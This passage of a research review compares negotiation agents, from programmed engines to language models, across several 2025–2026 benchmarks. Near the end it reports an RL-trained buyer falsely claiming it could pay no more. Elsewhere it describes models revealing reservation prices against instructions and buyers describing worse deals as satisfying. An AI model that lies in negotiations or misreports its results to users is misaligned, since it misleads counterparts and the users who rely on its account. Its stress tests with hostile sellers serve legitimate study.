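| ML2 | Imitates OPT2, with a separate learned rule for accepting | 79% | 62% | 98.5 | 65.1 |
| RL | Trial and error in isolated negotiations | 62% | 16% | 90.4 | 40.8 |
| OPT2 | Calculates the best offer from the trend in the counterpart's offers | 80% | 69% | 83.5 | 64.4 |
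| OPT | Calculates the best offer from the counterpart's last offer | 79% | 76% | 79.8 | 75.4 |
| IS | Tests possible offers against random guesses at the counterpart's limit | 69% | 23% | 71.4 | 30.6 |
| ML | Imitates OPT2 | 89% | 86% | 46.4 | 59.9 |
| RL2 | Trial and error with rivals present | 92% | 92% | 28.7 | 36.4 |
| RV | Fixed rules, adjusted for its other negotiations | 92% | 89% | −21.8 | −40.4 |
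| R | Fixed rules | 93% | 94% | −45.8 | −62.1 |

The differences among the top four in the balanced market were not statistically significant. R had the highest match rate in both markets and the lowest margin, and by the study's scoring, R's user would have done better making no deals.

RL, the second engine in the table, was trained by reinforcement learning, bargaining with one counterpart at a time for a reward that depended on the price of any deal. It had the highest margin of all the carriers when carriers were scarce, but its match rate fell from 62% in the balanced market to 16% when shippers were scarce. The few matches it made then earned about $255 each, compared with $146 in the balanced market. This fits an agent that holds out for a high price and loses most of its customers to cheaper rivals. Its average margin still ranked fifth of nine, so its profits suffered less than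 the drop in its match rate suggests.

RL trained against quite varied counterparts, drawn from five different engines, but never with a rival on its own side. A developer could miss this weakness even after testing a negotiator against many counterparts, if no test included such a rival. ANAC's rankings depended on which agents entered, and here the number of competitors mattered as well. The balanced market gave only a hint of the problem, because RL had the lowest match rate there but tied for first on margin.

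The researchers trained RL2 with one or two rivals competing for the same counterpart. As a carrier, it kept its match rate above 90% but made poor deals. As a shipper, it opened at about 94% of the most it could pay, and its counterparts accepted at once. It lost significantly to all eight other shippers in two of the three markets. The researchers blame an input that was meant to describe the agent's other negotiations. RL2 had no other negotiations in training, so the input never changed, and the researchers kept it fixed in the tournament too. The training may also have been too narrow in the opposite way from RL's, because at least two agents always competed for one customer. RL2 did relatively better as a shipper when carriers were scarce, where it came fifth and had the highest match rate.

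### Nine language models in the same market

The researchers built a smaller market for the language models. One model and three engines (R, OPT2 and ML2) competed on one side, with four engines on the other. Each model spent 40 simulated days in each role. The prompt gave the model its exact price limits and the history of offers, and the model replied with an action and a price.

| Negotiator | Match rate as carrier | Average margin as carrier ($) | Match rate as shipper | Average profit as shipper ($) |
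|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | 100% | 69 | 99% | 1,118 |
| OPT2 | 100% | 64 | 100% | 1,149 |
| R | 100% | −61 | 100% | 1,163 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 82% | 25 | 97% | 1,264 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 100% | −21 | 100% | 909 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B | 3% | 0 | 3% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 100% | −113 | 100% | 549 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 100% | −136 | 60% | 407 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 97% | −88 | 100% | 585 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 38% | −18 | 50% | 3 |
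| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 80% | −64 | 97% | 463 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 90% | −65 | 95% | 380 |

The number after each language model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The nine models were each compared with OPT2 and ML2 in both roles, making 36 comparisons. They lost 32 significantly and won none. Against R, the weakest engine, they lost ten, won four and drew four.

Two of those four wins mean little, because the smallest Llama and the largest DeepSeek model missed most of their chances to trade as carriers. They scored zero for each missed chance, which was better than R's average loss of $61. DeepSeek's model was matched on only one of its 40 days in that role. It typically took about 92 seconds to reply, and the limit was 90. The workstation's graphics card could not hold the whole model in memory, so its missed trades were mostly due to the hardware and the time limit.

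Llama 3.3 was the exception. As a shipper, it had the highest average profit of any participant. In day-by-day comparisons with the engines in its own market, it earned $111 more than ML2, $162 more than OPT2 and $140 more than R, but none of these differences was statistically significant over 40 days. It did worse as a carrier.

Some losses came from formatting errors. On one day, DeepSeek-R1's 7B model tried three times in a row to accept an offer while also stating an amount, which the rules did not allow, and forfeited the negotiation. A better interface might have treated the reply as an acceptance.

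These results apply to open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all released by early 2025 and run on one workstation with one prompt. Good conventional software beat these small and medium-sized language models at haggling over a number. The study included no frontier models, so it doesn't show whether the same software would beat the best models of 2026.

### Stronger models against a known counterpart

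*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including several then at the frontier. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, a model negotiates one price with a simulated buyer or seller. The counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden from the model. A program with known formulas decides each of the counterpart's offers, acceptances and exits. GPT-5.2 then puts the decision into words but cannot change it.

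This design makes failures easier to explain than in a negotiation between two language models, where either side could have caused a poor result. The researchers can also calculate a reference result, the best that a program could be expected to achieve if it knew the formulas and how common each type of counterpart was.

Each model negotiated 1,800 times. In a third of these negotiations, no price could satisfy both sides. In the rest, the model's score was the share it won of the gap between the two reservation prices, or zero if the negotiation failed.

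| Agent | Share of the gap won | Agreement rate when a deal was possible | Share of the reference result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 99.3% | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 69% | 95.1% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 99.2% | 67% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52% | 99.9% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 52.2% | 22% |
| Program conceding 30% per offer | 39% | 99.9% | 43% |
| Program conceding 1% per offer | 27% | 92.2% | 31% |

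Twelve of the 13 models beat all the programmed baselines. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, the model behind every agent in the MIT competition. This does not necessarily contradict the freight-market result, because the baselines were much weaker than OPT2 or ML2. With each offer, they moved a fixed percentage of the remaining distance toward their reservation price, and they had no opponent model. Neither study compares strong models with strong programs, since the freight-market study used weak models and this one used weak programs.

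The better models had similar agreement rates. Doubao had the highest rate but won far less than Claude Opus 4.6, which closed almost as many deals.

Unexpectedly, all 13 models won less in versions of the simulation where the counterpart's messages gave real clues to its stance than in versions where they gave almost none. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points of the gap for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically clear for nine of the models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to models conceding too much to a friendly counterpart and reacting badly to pressure. A programmed negotiator that reads only the offers doesn't have this weakness, although it can't benefit from the clues either. Most models did worst against a version of the counterpart that bargained hard and wrote messages designed to apply pressure.

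The researchers also gave some models extra information. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probability of each type of counterpart closed only 1% of its gap to the reference result, and giving it the counterpart's actual type closed the rest. Neither helped GPT-4o-mini much, and 98% of its much larger gap remained. Better estimates of the counterpart's type would therefore do little for GPT-4o-mini, because it could not make good use of even the correct type.

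### Deals worse than no deal

TERMS-Bench gave each model its reservation price as a single number, and the models almost always stayed within it. When no price could satisfy both sides, 12 of the 13 models never made a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one deal in 600 negotiations.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) made the agents calculate for themselves whether a deal was worth signing. A seller that produces goods for $30 each bargains with a shop that resells them for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds. The shop knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller does not. Demand varies by about 10 units around that average, and unsold goods are worth nothing.

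Suppose a shop with average demand of 40 considers buying 40 units for $2,300. Selling them all would bring in $2,400, so the deal seems to make $100. But the shop will sometimes have fewer than 40 customers, and it can't sell more than 40 units when there are more. On average, it will sell only 36:

$$60 \times \mathbb{E}[\min(D, 40)] \approx 60 \times 36.0 \approx 2{,}161$$

Here $D$ is demand. The shop should expect to lose about $139.

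Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba over 9,840 negotiations. In the main experiment of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The prompts told both sides to reject any deal that would lose them money.

| Tier | Models | Share of the possible surplus | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 0.0% |
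| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 19.2% |

GPT-4o-mini signed loss-making deals 36.2% of the time, compared with 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The first two were the only models in the study that could not reason at length before answering, but they were also the oldest, so the study can't show which difference explains their higher rates. In 79% of the loss-making deals, the shop paid more than its expected revenue. In the rest, the seller made the much simpler mistake of charging less than its production cost.

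GPT-4o-mini had a perfect record in TERMS-Bench when it only had to compare a price with a stated limit. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with resale values, costs and overheads, in which 32.6% of its deals lost money. The model seems to have trouble working out the limit, which ordinary code could do for it. Flagship models needed this help much less. When Liang and Xu paired flagships from different companies, only three of 1,440 deals lost money, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

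### What the theoretical benchmark adds

Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, an equilibrium in which each side also updates its beliefs correctly as offers arrive. The models took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, while the equilibrium average is 1.25. They eventually found nearly all the available surplus, but each round of delay reduced what they received. After that reduction, they kept 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% in equilibrium.

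The models also made little use of the other side's impatience. When each round cost the shop 60% of its profit and the seller only 10%, the shop's equilibrium share of the surplus was about 13%, but it got 40%. With the costs reversed, its equilibrium share was 91%, but it got 71%. Since sellers could have pressed impatient shops much harder, a tougher counterpart might exploit these models. The study did not test one, though, and an agent that demanded the equilibrium share might fail to reach a deal.

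A model's share also depended heavily on its counterpart. As the seller, Qwen3-Max kept 9% of the surplus against a copy of itself, 21% against Gemini-3-Pro and 34% against GPT-5.2. Testing it only against itself would have underestimated what it would earn as a seller and overestimated what it would earn as a buyer. Differences between the companies' models persisted when the researchers removed the messages and allowed only numerical offers, so persuasive writing doesn't fully explain them.

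### A counterpart that learns

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tested an agent that learned from one negotiation to the next, unlike any of the counterparts in the studies above. Six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and trade shares over five years, and the simulation then calculates the resulting trade and its effect on their economies. Each type of agent controlled three countries against another type controlling the other three.

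| Agent | Agreement rate | Economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Prompted language model | 75% | 57.1 |
| Language model with memory within each run | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC, the adaptive agent | 85% | 68.8 |

All the language-model agents used GPT-4o-mini, and here they outscored the rule-based program, another weak baseline that relied on simple rules of thumb and small proposals. TACTIC, which keeps notes on its opponents and on how past agreements worked out, scored higher on average than the other agents. Against the rule-based program, however, a simpler agent with memory scored slightly higher than TACTIC, with 65.4 to TACTIC's 63.1.

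TACTIC then played 20 runs in a row against the prompted model, which did not adapt. TACTIC's average score rose from 58.2 in the first three runs to 73.2 in the last three. The score of a version that kept no memory between runs also rose, from 58.4 to 65.2, so learning from earlier runs cannot explain the whole gain. The final 8-point difference between the two versions is a better estimate of the benefit of memory.

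This is a warning to anyone who plans to use the same prompt repeatedly against a counterpart that keeps records. But it isn't direct evidence of exploitation, because the countries can all gain from better agreements. Kong and colleagues report only the learning agent's scores for this test, so TACTIC's learning may have either hurt or helped the prompted model.

### How far to trust the rankings

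Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, examined whether a well-known benchmark, published by Abdelnabi and colleagues in 2024, can be used to rank models by negotiating skill. In the benchmark, six agents with private scores discuss a project, such as a construction plan, over 24 rounds and five issues. A deal succeeds if it satisfies at least five agents, including two with a veto.

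Carrasco Pollo and colleagues repeated the original experiments with more models and ran three of the models on all five of the benchmark's games. The models' relative performance varied from game to game, and the researchers conclude that the evidence does not support the claim that the benchmark can compare models objectively. They did confirm the original study's finding that agents told to be greedy or to sabotage the talks make the group's results worse.

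They also found errors in the scoring code. The code lowered the leading agent's minimum score by 10 points, which made more deals count as successes. If that agent failed to make a valid final proposal, the code used its last valid one instead. If a model omitted the tags around its public answer, the code sent the model's private notes to all the agents, and the benchmark recorded this as a leak of confidential information. This last error mainly affected weaker models and would have made them seem worse at keeping information confidential than they were.

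The success rates in the reproduction came from 20 runs per game. If two models each succeed about half the time, their measured rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. An earlier check, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* (Garcia, 2025), found that a single agent could often do about as well on the benchmark as several agents negotiating, so a high score may not require negotiating skill.

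TERMS-Bench's rankings have been more stable so far. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its invented prices with data on 831 Amazon products, the ranking of 11 models stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.90. But both versions used the same program as the counterpart, so the check did not test the effect of changing counterparts, which reshuffled ANAC's rankings.

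## Language models that know the other side's priorities but gain little from it

Much of the work on programmed negotiators goes into estimating what the opponent wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language models this information directly. In their experiments at Salesforce, the models mentioned the other side's priorities in their reasoning, usually correctly, but did not get better deals for themselves.

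### A car sale with the answers supplied

The language model Qwen3-235B played both buyer and seller in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. In every trial, the researchers gave each side new, private random weights for the terms. The buyer always wanted a lower price and the seller a higher one, but their preferences on terms such as the car's model or interior could match or differ. The researchers scaled each agent's utility so that 0 was as bad as walking away and 1 was its ideal deal.

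An informed agent also received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible. The prompt told the agent to exploit this list by using the critical items as leverage, to concede nothing without getting something in return, and to leave the other side with just enough to accept. Each condition had 100 trials.

| Who had the list | Buyer's utility, completed deals | Seller's utility, completed deals | No deal | Buyer's utility, failures counted as 0 | Seller's utility, failures counted as 0 |
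|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.566 | 0.388 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.586 | 0.387 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.561 | 0.314 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.627 | 0.360 |

Telling only the seller the other side's priorities did not help the seller, whether or not failed negotiations are counted. In completed deals, the buyer's utility rose by 0.069, which is unlikely to be chance, and the seller's fell by 0.044, which could be. If failed negotiations count as zero, the buyer's gain disappears and the seller's loss grows to about 0.07. But the failure rate is noisy, since a second run with neither side informed had only 5% failures.

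Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Informing the seller of the buyer's priorities again raised the buyer's utility in completed deals, by 0.070, while the seller's fell by 0.016. Informing the buyer of the seller's priorities slightly lowered the buyer's own utility, but the drop could be due to chance.

When both sides knew each other's priorities, their combined utility in completed deals rose from 1.096 to 1.148. But the benefit did not go to the side that held the information. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got prices within $1,000 of those who didn't. They probably could have charged more, because price made up only 17% of the buyer's utility.

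Some of this generosity may have come from the prompts, which also told both agents that making a deal was important and that they should converge. The reservation value was the utility of the worst contract the rules allowed, so almost any deal was better than no deal.

### Giving without asking

The researchers had a language model read the agents' reasoning and list what each agent thought the other side wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important features and the direction the counterpart preferred. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, and informed sellers improved more slowly. Before the first offer, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service, and picked the trade-in and the down payment as terms to push on. High accuracy is unsurprising when the agent has the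 other side's priorities in its prompt, but it rules out the explanation that the models ignored them.

Two further measures track how each offer differs from the agent's previous one:

$$c = \sum_{f} \max(0,\; d_f\,\Delta_f), \qquad g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

The first measure, $c$, is the offer's movement toward the counterpart. For each feature $f$ that the agent's reasoning mentions, $d_f$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which direction the agent thinks the counterpart wants, and $\Delta_f$ is the change in the offer on that feature. The second measure, $g$, is the agent's own gain. It averages the changes on the agent's $K$ most important features, counting a change as positive if it goes the agent's way. This average uses only the sign of each weight $\theta_k$.

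Suppose the seller of the machine has been asking for the middle price with slow delivery, and realises that the buyer wants speed. Price is scored 0, 0.5 or 1 from low to high, and delivery is scored 0 for slow and 1 for fast. If the seller switches to fast delivery at the same price, $c$ is 1. But $g$ is 0, because it counts only the seller's top priority, price, and the seller's utility drops from 0.65 to 0.35. If the seller instead offers fast delivery at the high price, $c$ is still 1 but $g$ is 0.5. The seller's utility then rises from 0.65 to 0.70, and the buyer's rises from 0.20 to 0.60.

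When agents in the car sale moved toward the counterpart's position, they typically gained almost nothing or lost ground themselves. When only one side had the list, that side usually got the least in return for its concessions. Qwen3's sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted, while its buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. DeepSeek-R1's buyers and sellers were both accommodating.

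The measure of own gain ignores how much each priority matters, so a profitable trade can score below zero. For example, if the machine's seller counts both price and delivery, its profitable trade scores $(0.5 - 1)/2 = -0.25$. The final utilities are therefore better evidence that the informed side gained little.

### A compulsory plan, and what it left out

To push the models to trade, the researchers then required each agent to write down, before every offer, a feature to concede, a feature to demand in return, and a package combining the two. Among informed agents, the average distance from the Pareto frontier barely changed, at 0.058 with the plan and 0.053 without it. Failures rose from 13% to 20%, which could be chance. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear improvement either.

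In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller responded by offering free accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal is a reasonable exchange, but the second cancels the first instead of building on it. Because both agents had to use the plan, the experiment can't show whether it would help one agent against another that didn't use it.

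In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a much smaller model of 4 billion parameters. When they told it to write down what the counterpart wanted, choose an action and predict the response, its average utility over four negotiation games fell from 0.454 to 0.353. Training the model on examples of the same steps, written by GPT-5.2, raised its utility to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on the actions alone.

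The trained versions that predicted the counterpart's next action more accurately earned more, while accuracy about the counterpart's preferences had little connection with earnings. This suggests that one thing the ranked list lacked was a prediction of what the counterpart would do next. The machine's seller may know that the buyer wants fast delivery, but to set a price it also needs to know whether the buyer will pay more or leave.

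### When models have to work out the priorities

Without a list, language models are much less accurate. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations over five issues between models from two families. On one issue, both sides wanted the same outcome. The models reached agreement in 154 negotiations, but only one deal was on the Pareto frontier.

| | Models' deals | Random deal acceptable to both |
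|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Share of joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Missed the best outcome on the shared-interest issue | 76.6% | 75.2% |

Two MiCRO agents would always reach the frontier but might need a great many offers, while these models took about six turns.

After each negotiation, a model read the transcript and named the counterpart's top priority. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Li and colleagues also gave the transcripts to a reader with its own priorities in such deals and changed only those priorities. The reader was right 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched the counterpart's and 51.6% when they were reversed. It was partly projecting its own preferences onto the counterpart, which a frequency model cannot do because it only counts offers.

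Better estimates again went with only slightly better deals. The half of the negotiations with the more accurate estimates lost 20.0% of the joint value, and the other half lost 21.3%. This comparison may understate the connection, because one model answered all the questions, even those about the other model family's negotiations.

### Do newer models use the information better?

Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 both date from the first half of 2025, but TERMS-Bench, the price-negotiation benchmark described earlier, offers some evidence about newer models. Zhang and colleagues found that no frontier model's beliefs about the counterpart became more accurate over ten rounds. The accuracy of a model's beliefs was also not closely related to its results. Grok 4.20 had the smallest belief error of the 13 models and won 60% of the gap between the reservation prices, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest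 error and won 64%.

But Claude Opus 4.7 did reach the reference result once it knew the counterpart's actual type, which included the reservation price. An agent can turn a reservation price almost directly into an offer, but with a list of priorities it still has to decide what to ask for in exchange. The newer models can therefore use the most convenient kind of information, but a benchmark with only one issue doesn't test whether they would trade ten terms against one another better than Qwen3.

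### The pull of the first price

In 123 car-sale trials involving a sedan, the final price correlated strongly with the first price anyone proposed and only weakly with how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. The correlation could have other causes, since an agent that opens high may also bargain harder later.

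Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, using 161 items from a collection of online classified ads. In some runs, they told the seller to open above its target price. In a third condition, they also warned the buyer about the tactic. The table shows the resulting rise in the final price as a share of the gap between the two sides' targets.

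| Model on both sides | Buyer not warned | Buyer warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 29% |
| Llama 3 | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 15% |

Warning the buyer helped every model not trained to reason at length, but it didn't remove the effect for any of them. Models trained to reason at length did better. When the buyer was QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, the effect was about a third smaller without a warning and disappeared with one. OpenAI's o1 resisted better than GPT-4o only when warned.

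GPT-4o buyers often reported more satisfaction after paying more, apparently because they had talked the seller down from a high opening price. A user who relied on the agent's own account would not notice the worse deal.

Responding to an opening offer can be reasonable, because a high price may be a sign that the seller has a high limit. Programmed negotiators can also be vulnerable to early offers. Agent K adjusted its target to its opponent's offers, so stingy early offers would lower its demands. A Boulware agent that follows only the clock would not react to them.

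Who names the first price also matters. In a simulated camera sale, *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports lower average prices when the buyer made the first offer. As buyers, smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini sometimes offered one price and then made lower counter-offers.

### Measuring how language models concede

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, looked at the whole sequence of offers. They compared human negotiators with four OpenAI models in the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

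$$y(x) = d + b\tanh(ax - c)$$

Here $x$ is the round and $y$ the price offered. The offers range around a central price $d$, and $b$ is half the distance they can cover. The pace is $a$, and $c$ shifts the steepest part of the curve earlier or later. Burstiness is the product of $a$ and $b$, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and measures how fast the agent concedes at its fastest. The Concession-Rigidity Index measures how briefly it does so over $T$ rounds:

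$$\text{CRI} = 1 - \frac{1.32}{|a|\,T}$$

The fraction is roughly the share of the negotiation that the agent spends conceding quickly, at two thirds of its top speed or more. With $a = 1$ and six rounds, the index is 0.78, meaning one short burst. A value near 0 is supposed to mean steady concessions. (Elsewhere the paper describes the index as the share of turns in which the agent refuses to concede, which is a different quantity.)

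| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's burstiness | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's burstiness | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $230,000 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

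In ordinary-language negotiations, humans settled halfway between the buyer's and seller's limits, while the models settled closer to the seller's limit. Model sellers scored fairly close to human sellers, and most of the difference was among the buyers.

GPT-4.1-mini's buyer made offers centred on $225,000 and paid a median price of $225,000, the lowest the seller could accept. It barely conceded, so Shah and colleagues seem wrong to interpret its flat curve as excessive compliance. The index can't distinguish an agent that concedes steadily from one that hardly concedes.

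Sellers run by GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often revealed their reservation prices early, against instructions. When the two sides could exchange only numbers, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini revealed theirs early. Neither case involved prompt injection. GPT-4.1-nano's sellers still got the best price of the four models in conversation, so their buyers may not have used what they learned. In one of Hua and colleagues' simulated markets, their untrained model, acting as a buyer, also disclosed its budget or the most it could pay in 62% of its opening messages.

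The researchers also varied how desperate each side was and what alternatives it had. When the prompts included details of the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in five of them. The buyers' prompts for these tests gave $225,000 as the target price, so buyers that stuck to it may simply have been following instructions.

### Boulware or Conceder?

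The fitted curve can take more shapes than the Boulware and Conceder formula, including one where an agent holds firm, concedes in the middle and then holds firm again. But neither burstiness nor the rigidity index includes $c$, which determines when the concessions happen. An agent that concedes at the start and one that concedes at the deadline could have identical scores, so these two measures can't distinguish a Boulware agent from a Conceder.

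Hua and colleagues report average offers that make this easier to judge. They scaled a buyer's offers so that 0 was the buyer's target price and 1 was the seller's listed price.

| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| After training | −1.48 | −0.73 | −0.22 | 0.01 |

The untrained buyer made 76% of its total movement by its second offer and 90% by its third. A Conceder with $\beta = 4$ would do the same if the fourth offer marks the end of the session. The trained buyer was a milder Conceder, making half of its movement by the second offer. Training changed its opening offer more than its pace of concession. It started far enough below its target that it could concede early and still end up close to the target.

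Stronger models concede in different ways. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues identified five styles, including opening with a strong demand and holding it, opening strongly and then conceding, and mostly accepting what is offered. Each model kept its style against every kind of counterpart. A counterpart that recognised the model could therefore predict roughly how it would concede, much as it could predict a programmed agent's concessions from its code.

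### Adding an explicit opponent model

If language models read messages well but use the information poorly, a program could keep track of the estimates for them. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, combined GPT-4.1 with the kind of Bayesian model that ANAC agents used. GPT-4.1 turns each message into a simple signal, such as "this party cares about price". The program then updates the probability of each candidate preference profile $h$ using both the offer $d_t$ and the signal $z_t$:

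$$P(h \mid d_t, z_t) \propto P(d_t \mid h)\,P(z_t \mid h)\,P(h)$$

If a profile gives price a weight of 0.7, a party with that profile has a 0.7 chance of naming price as important. In the earlier Bayesian example, the buyer could not tell from the machine seller's first two offers whether price or delivery mattered more. If the seller had said that price mattered most, the buyer's estimate of the probability that price mattered more would have risen from 50% to 70%. The third offer would then have raised it to 95%, compared with 88% without the message.

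The researchers tested the method on the sports-facility game from the benchmark that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues re-examined. Only three of the game's 720 possible deals satisfy all six parties. The researchers ran each method 500 times and measured error as the mean squared error in the leading party's estimates of the others' scores.

| Method, used by all six parties | Error | All six satisfied | At least five satisfied, including both veto holders |
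|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | no estimate | 37% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 estimates the scores directly | 163 | 32% | 69% |
| Bayesian model, offers only | 189 | 56% | 92% |
| Bayesian model, offers and messages | 159 | 62% | 89% |

The combined method had the smallest error and satisfied all six parties most often, but accuracy does not explain the results. GPT-4.1's direct estimates were more accurate than those of the model that used only offers, yet they led to far fewer agreements, fewer even than using no estimates. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method helped because its errors were more even across the parties, but the offers-only model had the most uneven errors and still came second. Perhaps a Bayesian model helps by keeping the estimates consistent from one round to the next, but the experiment did not test this.

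When only the leading party used an opponent model, reading the messages made almost no difference. All six parties were satisfied in 46% of runs with messages and 45% without. These rates also measure the group's success, so they don't show whether a party with better estimates gets a better deal for itself, which the informed sellers in the car sale failed to do.

The method also assumes that the parties broadly tell the truth. If the machine's seller had falsely said that delivery mattered most, the buyer's estimate of the probability that price mattered most to the seller would have fallen to 30%. After the third offer it would have recovered only to 76%, below the 88% it would have reached if the buyer had ignored the message.

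## Training and fixed limits as protection against hostile counterparts

Developers can protect a negotiator more directly than by adding an opponent model. They can train the language model on the results of its negotiations until it bargains harder, or they can set limits in ordinary code, which a counterpart cannot change through persuasion.

### Training on the price

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices that earned more reward more likely. Price bargaining suits this method because a program can calculate the reward from the agreed price, without a person or another model to judge. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters this way to act as a buyer.

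The buyer practised on 802 Amazon products against an untrained copy of the same model, with up to six rounds per negotiation. Both sides saw the product's description and list price. The buyer also knew its own budget and the seller its own cost, but neither knew the other's figure. When they made a deal, the buyer's reward was

$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

where $B$ is the budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the price. For a bottle of cologne with a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24, a price of $30 earns 0.79 and a price of $56 earns nothing. A failed negotiation also earns 0. If the buyer offered more than its budget or broke the required format, the negotiation ended with a reward of −1. Some products cost the seller more than the buyer's budget, so walking away was the best possible result.

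At each training step, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products. The training program compared the eight attempts for each product and adjusted the model toward the better ones. Training ran for 60 steps, or about 30,000 negotiations.

The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. In the first 12 training steps it learned to open much lower, and by step 20 its offers were so low that sellers kept walking away. It then raised its opening offers a little, and more negotiations ended in a deal. After step 30 it lowered them again, but this time about 90% of negotiations succeeded. Liu and colleagues credit this last phase to better persuasion, though they did not test the buyer with its messages removed.

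Two sample negotiations over the cologne show how training changed the buyer. The untrained buyer offered $50, then announced that $56 was its maximum and paid it. The trained buyer opened at $10, and the seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25 and then $30, adding that it could "go no higher", and the seller accepted. The buyer's claim was false, since it had another $26 to spend. This fits the earlier evidence that rewarding only the deal encourages deception.

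### Begging, insulting and unyielding sellers

Liu and colleagues tested the buyer on 128 new products. They made some sellers hostile by adding a short paragraph to their instructions, telling them to plead desperately, to use insults and threats, or to refuse almost every offer. They also tested the buyer against GPT-5.4, which it had not faced in training. The table gives average rewards.

| Seller | Trained buyer, 30B | Its agreement rate | GPT-5.4 as buyer | Its agreement rate | Kimi K2 Thinking as buyer, 1,000B |
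|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.342 |
| Begging | 0.695 | 76.6% | 0.380 | 89.3% | 0.290 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 73.2% | 0.227 | 63.7% | 0.067 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | 40.0% | 0.026 | 6.6% | −0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 75.0% | 0.182 | 91.4% | 0.106 |

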